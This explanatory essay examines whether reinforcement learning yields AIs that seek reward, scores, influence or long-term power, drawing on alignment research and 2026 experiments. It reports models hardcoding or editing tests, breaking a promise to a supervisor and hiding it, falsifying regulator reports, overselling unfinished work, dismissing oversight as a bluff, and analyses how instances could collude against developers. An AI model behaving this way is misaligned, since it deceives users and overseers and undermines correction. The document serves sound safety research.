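Reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive only if the AI already acts on it sometimes, even if that motive would earn more reward. This is the core of Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce reward optimizers. He defines these as agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

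Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite. Most of those thoughts were about the friends, the nearby shop and the need to take out a wallet. If the person had also been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would be strengthened too, and they might gradually come to care about reward itself, but reward doesn't create the thought. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what the signal does without implying that anyone wants it.

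Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash away. The robot eventually learns that pressing the button changes what it cares about. If it cares about trash being put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care more about buttons and less about trash. Turner expects most agents to come to care about something that accompanied reward in the past, and then to protect that goal.

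Two common arguments suggest instead that training produces agents that want reward. The first relies on theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the behavior with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to explore far more than any real agent would. If they applied to real agents, a person's own learning would force them to cross the world for cocaine just because the drug would be very rewarding. The second argument is that training selects for reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly want it.

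Critics of the essay thought this underestimated how often reward and the task differ. If human raters judge an AI's answers, the AI can almost always do slightly better by considering what the raters will like than by considering only the task. Because this small advantage would appear in nearly every episode, gradient descent would steadily favor an AI that thinks about its raters. This is a good objection to the idea that AIs will simply want to complete tasks as intended, but a weaker argument that they will want reward itself, because an AI that thinks about what the raters will like may want only their approval or a high score.

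Turner's argument fits score-seeking fairly well. Meeting the grader's criteria correlates with reward on nearly every task, and models think about meeting them while they work. A score-seeker would also fail Turner's test for a reward optimizer if the reward on offer were only a number it could overwrite, though it might still constantly hack the tests it is given.

In December 2025, Turner argued that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to earn reward, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function. He considered nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming. As evidence that models did not care about the signal, he cited an older experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude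 model by stages toward modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from a 2024 model and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then. The experiment also tested only for tampering with the reward function. As Turner acknowledged, an AI could choose every action to get reward without tampering with it, and researchers had no reliable way to detect this from the AI's behavior.

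The two categories can be hard to tell apart. A reader of Turner's restatement mentioned an AI that had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or only an input to it. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the original essay, agreed with Turner that nobody should assume AIs want reward by definition. But he considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests a real example of reward-seeking, and complained that "maximizing reward" could mean several things.

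Turner has also moved toward his critics' view, and in 2025 he thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022. He gave three reasons. First, models learn from pretraining that smart AIs are supposed to want reward, and they may act that way once they see themselves as smart AIs. Second, it has been easier than he expected to give a language model a particular priority, which could be reward. Third, models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts about it that training strengthens. He withdrew his earlier argument that agents would form other goals before they learned what reward was.

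He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose, more than 70% of the time and in varied situations, to increase its reward signal rather than complete the task. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, without developers having told or shown it how to maximize reward. A score-seeker that cheated on every test it could would not meet this demanding standard.

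### Reward, return and influence

AIs can also differ in how much of their own future they care about. The classic reward-seeker wants reward on the current episode. Mallen describes a narrower variant that cares only about whatever will reinforce its current action. In policy-gradient training, that is the action's return, which for an action at time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose value. If an agent receives rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 1 over four steps and γ is 0.9, the returns on its four actions are about 2.5, 2.8, 0.9 and 1. The return on the third action doesn't include the 2 points from the second step, because they came before it, so a return-on-the-action seeker would treat them as irrelevant at that point.

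With the usual single reward at the end and no discounting, every action's return equals the reward on the episode. An AI that pursues each action's return then behaves the same as one that pursues the episode's reward, so training does little to favor either. When developers reward separate steps by slightly different standards, training favors the AI that pursues each action's own return. Mallen finds this kind of AI less plausible if an action is just one piece of text.

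Because of quirks in training algorithms, even return doesn't perfectly predict which behaviors training selects. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%, so an extremely high return may strengthen an action no more than a moderately high one. For simplicity, suppose training counts any return above 1 as 1. An action with a 10% chance of returning 20, and otherwise 0, has an average return of 2, so a return-seeker prefers it to an action that always returns 1. But the risky action gets only 0.1 units of reinforcement on average, compared with 1 for the safe action, so an influence-seeker would choose the safe one.

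Other algorithms reinforce an attempt for doing better than other attempts at the same task. In the earlier example of four attempts at one bug, two succeeded and the average reward was 0.5, so each success had a factor of +0.5. If one successful attempt could make the other fail, the average would fall to 0.25 and its own factor would rise to +0.75. An AI that wants to do better than the other attempts would have a reason to sabotage them, while an ordinary reward-seeker would gain nothing from it. These variants show that wanting reward is not the only motivation we might expect in an AI that understands its training. With perfect knowledge, the AI that gains the most influence might be one that wants influence itself.

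### Honest tests

Developers could try to distinguish some of these motives by truthfully offering the AI a high reward for behaving badly, or by giving it full control of its weights and training process inside a sealed environment. The AI can expect that developers may not deploy it if it misbehaves. The table applies each motive's definition to an offer of high reward for sabotaging a program.

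| What the AI wants | If it believes the offer | If it suspects a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Accepts, even if developers will later train the tendency away | Declines if honest work seems likely to earn more |
| Return on the action | Accepts if the reward will count toward this action's return | Declines if it expects a lower return |
| Influence | Declines, to avoid being noticed and removed | Declines |
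| A high score | Accepts if it thinks sabotage is now what the grader wants, but may ignore a chance just to overwrite a number | Follows the criteria it thinks really apply |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | Usually declines, because it needs to be deployed | Declines |
| What developers intended | Declines | Declines |

Developers learn something about an AI's motivation if it accepts the offer, but they learn little if it declines, because even a reward-seeker has good reason to doubt them. They could interrupt the test as soon as the AI misbehaves and train against what they saw. If honest work earns 12 points, and sabotage earns 15 if the offer is real and nothing if it is fake, a reward-seeker should accept only if it is more than 80% sure that the offer is real. Developers can build a reputation for telling the truth in such tests, though Mallen warns that this may not be enough.

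Training against the results could make matters worse. An AI that loses reward for accepting an offer might learn to disbelieve the next one, or training might strengthen a desire for influence. Mallen points out that the second change could feel natural to the AI. Earning reward and surviving selection went together in all its earlier training. When a test separates them, an AI that had seemed to want reward might find that it would rather avoid being noticed.

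Real AIs will probably have mixed motives, but a small interest in long-term power shouldn't change the test's result much, because it would have to outweigh the large immediate reward on offer. The test is therefore better at finding AIs driven mainly by reward than at ruling out a minor but dangerous goal.

### Characters from pretraining

All of these motives are defined by their place in the training process. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, proposes that the AI's character matters more. According to the paper, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so one can predict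 the effect of a training example by asking what that character is like.

This explains some otherwise surprising results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for the same insecure code. Someone who puts flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious if they do it secretly, but may just be following instructions if the customer asked for them.

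The reasoning resembles Bayesian inference, with outputs as the evidence:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character gives this output

A model might initially give 99% of its weight to a careful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. If the careful character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time and the malicious one does so 50% of the time, one example of insecure code raises the malicious character's weight to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the prompt requests insecure code and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the weights don't change. Marks and colleagues discuss this strict Bayesian version of their model but think it is probably too strong.

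Researchers have also found that a trained Assistant uses many of the same internal representations as characters in ordinary text. In one study, a pattern of activity that controlled the broad misbehavior of such models was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Some of the Assistant's behavior is also hard to explain by reward. When Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AIs often mention them.

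On this view, an AI might care about scores because it plays a conscientious student, or cheat because it plays a dishonest contractor. When training rewards a hack that nobody asked for, a pure score-seeker should mainly learn more about what graders accept. But if the reward makes the Assistant character more dishonest, the AI may also start lying in conversations where there is no score to gain.

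A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* had raised a related objection. Anthropic trains Claude's character partly on text Claude writes and on documents about Claude, and the reader thought these methods fit poorly into a theory of selection. Mallen replied that the behavioral selection model deliberately covers more than reward. Choosing which of an AI's outputs to train on is also a selection process, though it may be complicated to draw.

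The reply is correct, but it leaves the behavioral selection model with less predictive power. The two insecure-code experiments reinforced the same code but had different effects, and a graph of which actions earn reward can't explain the difference. Predicting it requires knowing which characters the AI learned in pretraining and what each would do in response to a given prompt. The behavioral selection model can include this information in the implicit prior and in the AI's context-dependent motives, but the information has to come from something like the persona account.

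The persona account may not cover everything an AI does either. Marks and colleagues consider a "router" that learns to switch between characters. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the router might learn to pick whichever character is holding a user's attention, even if none of the characters wants engagement. A router could pursue a high score in the same way. The Assistant's preferences also seem to affect text outside its own replies. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. It chose the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs, the model before post-training gave each result a probability of about one half.

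Marks and colleagues had not noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they thought it could become less useful as post-training grows further. More training gives an AI more chances to learn goals that don't belong to any familiar character. It also gives small differences in reward more time to matter, including the rare differences between reward and score.

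## What do experiments show about what trained models pursue?

Experiments from 2026 show that some trained models change how they work when they come to believe that a grader wants something different. This is good evidence that these models respond to what graders want and don't just repeat habits that happened to earn reward, but it doesn't show why. The models may be pursuing reward, a high score, or a more distant goal that a good grade would help them reach.

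The experiments measure reward-seeking in Meinke's broad sense, which covers any model that works out what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. This is independent of reward hacking, so a model can do both, neither, or either one alone.

| | Acts as developers intended | Earns reward through unintended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Writes an honest solution because a grader would probably catch hardcoded answers | Hardcodes the answers after concluding that this would earn more |
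| Doesn't reason about reward | Solves the task without considering what earns reward | Steers a boat in circles to collect points, with no concept of reward |

A developer who only counts hacks can't distinguish the two models that behave as intended. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" or "grader-sycophancy" for the broad tendency, because a model may be trying to please some form of imagined oversight without thinking about training reward specifically.

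### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can tell such models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. In their July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the size of this effect.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often suspect that such statements are tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a transcript in which a model followed the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. Taken at face value, the choice would have counted as evidence against reward-seeking.

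The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the model. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They then trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what graders, users and executives like, but not how AIs respond, because the model might otherwise imitate the AIs it read about. The researchers call this contrastive synthetic document finetuning, or contrastive SDF.

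Most of the preferences concerned coding style. One was whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. A model has little reason to favor either style unless it cares about someone who does.

Each experiment used two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the copies write comprehensions:

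grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

If the copies write comprehensions in 90% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative if the model favored users and zero if it ignored both the grader and users.

The measure needs a party with the opposite preference because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference. Researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned of a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model motivated only to help users might assume that users like whatever the grader likes. When the documents describe users as wanting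 the opposite, that assumption no longer explains why a model follows the grader.

The researchers also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with the fictional EU law, which they expected models to care about least.

### Sensitivity to graders during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten of these, the model also faced a conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of its code.

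They reported the results mainly in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

gap in log-odds = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two copies' rates. For rates of 90% and 30%, the gap is about 3.0.

Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor over users, the leadership and EU law grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The estimated probability that it grew was almost 100% in each case. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. If training had just made the model more willing to follow anyone the documents described, those gaps should have grown too.

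The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

Better recall may explain part of the increase. All four checkpoints could state the implanted preferences about equally well when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned them more often in their written reasoning, and a model can act on a belief only if it recalls it. On the ten sets with conflicts, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter discarded about 99% or more of the earliest checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets, so the check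 relies on little data.

The researchers also considered whether a model that gets better at programming might come to associate coding style more closely with graders than with users. They suggested a test in which the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but had not yet run it.

The result fits the earlier argument that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning about graders when that reasoning helps across many tasks. But it comes from one training run, and the researchers didn't vary the number of tasks, so it doesn't show that task variety was the cause.

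### When honesty depends on the grader

A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In one test, a coding agent needed a file-editing tool to finish its task. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, along with the gaps calculated from those rates.

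| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. It already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after learning from either set of documents. The researchers suspect this was because both sets drew attention to honesty and promises.

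In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and that keeping its word would make them fail. So it made the promise, immediately broke it by using the tool, and didn't mention this to the user.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. These are only two tests, and the documents described situations much like the one with the promise. The tests also used checkpoints without safety training, so they don't show how often a released model would lie for a better grade.

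### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

To check contrastive SDF, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when users were the opposing party.

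On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader, but less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. Training had moved the preference in the intended direction without fully reversing it. The method therefore seems better at detecting that a model has changed than at ranking what it cares about, so it supports the comparison between o3 checkpoints more than any claim about whose wishes matter most to a particular model.

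The researchers then tested two reward hackers they had not trained. Redwood Research had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for code that passed unit tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. The table shows their average grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
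| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which agrees with its larger increase.

After the training, the model followed the grader's style preferences much more closely, even though the documents never mentioned test files. This is the study's best evidence against an explanation based only on habit, because a model that had only learned to edit test files would not be expected to change how it builds lists. The model had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

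Other models may generalize less from learning to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Models from the gpt-oss family that had learned to hack some problems hacked others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The jump from 33 to 86 points may therefore reflect the properties of gpt-oss as much as the effects of reward-hacking training.

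A small gap is also harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models often failed to recall the implanted beliefs during complex tasks. A gap near zero on a new model could mean that the model doesn't care about graders or that the documents didn't work.

### A gap that several motives could produce

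Even a perfect measurement of the grader gap wouldn't show which kind of AI produced it, because four different kinds would all have a large gap. Suppose a coding agent learns that the grader gives higher scores to code with comprehensions. A reward-seeker will write them for the reward, and a score-seeker will write them to meet the grader's criteria. An influence-seeker will write them because high reward strengthens the cognitive pattern behind its choice, and a schemer will write them because good results help it reach deployment.

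The study's definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes all of these motives. It also counts evaluation graders and deployment monitors as graders, even if no reward reaches a training algorithm. The results therefore support Mallen and Shlegeris's prediction that training can favor AIs that pursue something close to selection, but they don't support any particular motive of that kind over the others. They are also compatible with a kludge that includes a drive to please graders in coding tasks and other drives elsewhere.

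### A toy environment with a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment on the same o3 run. The model was instructed to give one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn more reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one.

The experimenters then renamed the field that contained the hint. As training went on, the model also increasingly exploited hints in fields with names like "score" and "grade". It did not exploit the hint when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". This pattern makes it less likely that the model was using any conspicuous clue in the prompt. It also fits score-seeking well, because the model responded to several words for being judged well, not just to "reward". But a model that pursues training reward could treat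 "score" as another name for it.

When the experimenters wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it. It sometimes gave the odd number even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it.

Threats had a limited effect. The model sometimes still exploited the hint when told that someone would almost certainly check the answer. When told that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, the model often reasoned that this was a bluff because there would be too much data to review.

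Readers disagreed about what kind of AI would do this. One thought the behavior suggested an AI that wants reward on the current episode, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid such an obvious sign of misalignment. The experimenter replied that the model had little reason to look aligned because it hadn't yet had safety training. The model might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that nobody would retrain it heavily over a trick in a toy problem. The experimenter doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a secret long-term goal, since it couldn't do long tasks, but concluded that its behavior couldn't settle the question.

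This also complicates the proposed tests that try to separate such motives by making the model a truthful offer. These tests work only if the model believes the offer, but almost any mention of reward led it to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. Safety training may have weakened the underlying tendency or taught the model to recognize this kind of test. The experimenter thought both had happened, and noted that the released o3 still hacked rewards in ordinary use.

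### Awareness of graders inside the model

A model's written reasoning only partly reveals these tendencies. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, though their grader gaps differed greatly. But across a wider range of tasks, including games, OpenAI found that reasoning about reward, grading and oversight increased during capabilities training.

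The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. These included episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. But awareness of grading doesn't necessarily affect what a model does, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how often the model seeks reward.

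The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so its awareness of grading was affecting its actions. The changes were mostly superficial, though. The model used fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misbehavior. They also found the representation less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments, so a model might track its grader closely during training and think about it much less when it works for a customer.

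### Ordinary use

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports a different kind of evidence, based mostly on long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his experience, the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while implying that they had finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. It tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice.

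Other AIs were not reliable reviewers. A misleading write-up could convince a reviewer that the work was complete, sometimes even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated could look better than honest runs that had achieved more. But when he asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

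That admission is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to deceive him. Greenblatt suspects instead that training rewarded models for leaving out parts they might visibly fail at. He uses AIs in unusual ways, on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and expects people who work closely with them on typical programming tasks to see fewer of these problems. He gave about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought similar problems would very likely persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

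Researchers disagree about how to reconcile such reports with the experiments. Some think the problems in daily use are more like reflexes than the pursuit of a goal. Opus will accept that a particular user dislikes overselling, then oversell to that user again. If it wanted to satisfy the user, or even to persuade a careless judge that the user was satisfied, it should have adjusted. They add that an AI that always sought reward on the episode would be far less useful than current models, because it would keep trying tricks that worked in training but obviously can't work in a customer's project.

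Others reply that models hack fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that in contrastive SDF experiments they adapt to what they believe graders want. Those who emphasize reflexes accept that models do this in some settings. The two sides now mainly disagree about how far the behavior extends beyond tasks that resemble training.

The little data available suggests that explicit reasoning about graders is much rarer in ordinary work. In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task in about 0.01% of conversations. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% for the o3 checkpoints, because those models had no safety training and the tests were meant to provoke such reasoning.

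Continued overselling isn't conclusive evidence of habit, either. A "conditioning" reward-seeker, which acts as though it is in training regardless of the evidence, would try to satisfy an imagined grader and could ignore what the actual user had said. Good behavior in daily use is also ambiguous evidence of what a model pursues. If developers train a model on realistic requests with complicated grading criteria, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A score-seeker that had learned this would behave well wherever it expected similar criteria.

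### How often do current models hack?

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic hack much less than competitors' models, at least on one independent benchmark. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported the first results from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

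| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on the honeypots that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with one of its standard setups. The difference between that result and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may reflect real progress, but the tests also differed.

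A model that rarely hacks may still care about graders. It may have learned that graders usually catch cheating, or it may recognize the test, as Fable 5.2 seemed to when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. Contrastive SDF could help test for this. If the model has a small grader gap even when it clearly recalls the implanted preferences, its good behavior probably doesn't depend on expecting a careful grader.

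### Telling the motives apart

Researchers could use the same method to separate motives that the grader gap combines, by changing other beliefs. Each row of the table describes a pair of opposite beliefs to train into two copies of a model, and whether the copies should behave differently if the AI has one clear motive.

| Opposite beliefs | Reward | High score | Looking successful to users | Long-term power | Habit |
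|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training uses the grader's verdict, or discards it | Differs | Same | Same | Probably differs | Same |
| The grader reads only the final summary, or ignores it | Differs | Differs | Same | Differs | Same |
| Users admire long lists of completed steps, or distrust them | Same | Same | Differs | Same | Same |
| Graders can affect the AI's long-term goal, or have no power over it | Same | Same | Same | Differs | Same |

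An agent might write a polished summary of unfinished work. If it does so only when it believes the grader reads the summary, it is probably aiming at reward or a score. Checking whether it still does so when training discards the grader's score would help distinguish the two. If it changes the summary to suit the user's taste, it probably wants to look successful to that user. If its behavior stays the same in all these cases, habit is the best explanation, provided the agent had the new beliefs in mind as it worked.

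The July study measured models' sensitivity to what graders prefer, but left open whether the models were schemers or score-seekers. Testing how beliefs about graders' power affect a model's behavior would address that question. A schemer should lose interest in pleasing graders who can't affect its plans, while a score-seeker would still want a high mark from them. Real models may have several of these motives at once, in which case researchers would have to compare the sizes of the effects.

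These experiments depend on models learning exactly the intended belief, which doesn't always happen. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would hide its abilities, researchers tried to teach it that developers would erase some of its knowledge if it scored too well on a benchmark. In some runs, it instead concluded that developers had already erased the knowledge, and it did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer smart enough to do well. Anyone who looked only at its scores might have mistaken this for a strategy to protect itself.

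Researchers can also try to change a model's beliefs by inserting a sentence into its written reasoning, such as a supposed memory of what the grader prefers. This takes far fewer resources than training on documents, but it may not affect a model that does its important reasoning without writing it down. Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity directly, though nobody knows whether this can produce a belief as specific as "the leadership wants honesty but the grader wants the task finished". Capable models may notice any of these changes.

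The existing validation checks whether the method identifies the one party that a model had learned to please. If researchers could build models with weak, moderate and strong versions of the same motive, they could check whether the measured gap grows in proportion to the motive's strength. They could also track the gap during training with and without inoculation prompts, which state that the rewarded behavior is what developers want. If models learn to put graders first because reward conflicts with the developers' wishes, the gap should grow more slowly with those prompts.

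## Would score-seeking AIs cooperate with each other or with their developers?

AIs that want high scores have less reason than schemers to work together against their developers, and more reason to accept a deal from the developers. A company may run thousands of copies, or instances, of one model at once. These instances share the same weights but can have separate interests, because each may care only about the score for its own work.

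### Shared and separate interests

Suppose a schemer wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. An instance repairing a date converter and another reviewing a contract both want those paperclips, and neither cares which instance brings them about. Either would accept a low score, or even its own shutdown, if that helped the other succeed. This is true only if the schemer has the same goal in both contexts. If a model schemed for animal welfare in some conversations and for something else in others, its instances would have less reason to cooperate.

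In Redwood Research's post on fitness-seekers, Mallen calls actions "terminal allies" of the current action if they unconditionally work toward the same thing. A score-seeker's allies are the actions that a grader judges together with its own. The instance repairing the date converter is allied with its own earlier edits but gains nothing if the contract reviewer gets a high score. A score-seeker that reviews another instance's work therefore has reason to report misbehavior. An AI that wants only the return on its current action has no allies, even within its own episode.

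The number of allies a score-seeker has depends on how developers divide the work. If they ask one AI to advance the company's whole research program, it may see months of work as a single task with a single score. They could instead give many instances small tasks with separate scores, such as improving one part of pretraining on a limited budget. Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seeking risks suggests this approach but notes that the instances would collaborate less well on the larger goal, much like departments in a bureaucracy.

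### Two obstacles to a joint plan

An example with invented numbers shows when a score-seeker would join other instances in a plan that developers don't want. Honest work scores 8. The joint plan scores 10 for each instance that takes part, unless developers detect it, in which case each scores 0. If d is the probability of detection, contributing pays when

10(1 − d) > 8

This is true when d, the chance of detection, is below 20%. Contributing is worth 9 points on average when d is 10%, but only 7 when d is 30%.

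Even when a plan would raise scores on average, each instance may prefer to let the others take the risk. Suppose ten instances could join a plan that needs only nine. If it works, all ten score 10, except that each contributor separately runs a 10% risk that developers catch it and give it 0. A contributor's expected score is therefore 9. An instance that expects the other nine to contribute can hold back and get 10, which economists call free riding. If two or more instances reason this way, the plan fails. Whichever instances end up in control of the scores could try to reward each helper according to its contribution, but they might judge contributions poorly, so some temptation to hold back would remain. Schemers have less of this problem because each cares more about the plan's success than about its own score.

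The other obstacle is that helpers must trust a promise to repay them afterward. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and offers him a lift in return for payment in town. Once they arrive, the traveler already has what he wanted, and paying would only cost him money. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. In a joint plan, the early helpers are like the driver, and the instance that finally controls the scores is like the traveler.

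Mallen writes that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents that don't pay. It strengthens an action according to what happens afterward, and by the time repayment is due, the help has already arrived. Such agents follow causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best consequences from now on. If a helper must neglect its own task and scores 0 without repayment, it should contribute only when

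10 · r · (1 − d) > 8

Here r is the probability that it gets its 10 points. With a 10% chance of detection, the helper must be more than 89% sure of repayment.

### Why the obstacles may fail

Unlike the traveler, who has to pay money, an AI that already controls the scoring can give every helper the maximum score while giving up almost nothing. Caring slightly about the other instances would be enough to make it do so, as would a rule of thumb in favor of deals that greatly benefit others and require little of it. Helpers that understood this could expect to be rewarded without a binding promise. Mallen therefore takes little comfort from the theoretical difficulty of collusion.

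Training AIs in teams could remove their separate interests. If developers train AIs on real work, they may reward each action according to an estimate of how much it contributed to the success of the whole deployment. The AI might then regard the whole deployment as its current task. Fifty agents that share one score would have a common interest in raising it, just as the actions in a single episode all serve one score. Mallen is quite uncertain how this would work in practice. Developers have no training set of whole deployments, so they would probably have to train the estimator on shorter tasks and hope that it generalized.

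Similar models may also reason alike. If ten copies receive the same prompt, an instance has little reason to expect the other nine to contribute while it alone holds back. If it treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, it contributes, because it expects 9 points if all contribute and 8 if none do. This argument is weaker when copies have seen different things. For example, fresh copies of Mythos 5 disagreed with the instance in the middle of the task about whether that instance's evidence was real.

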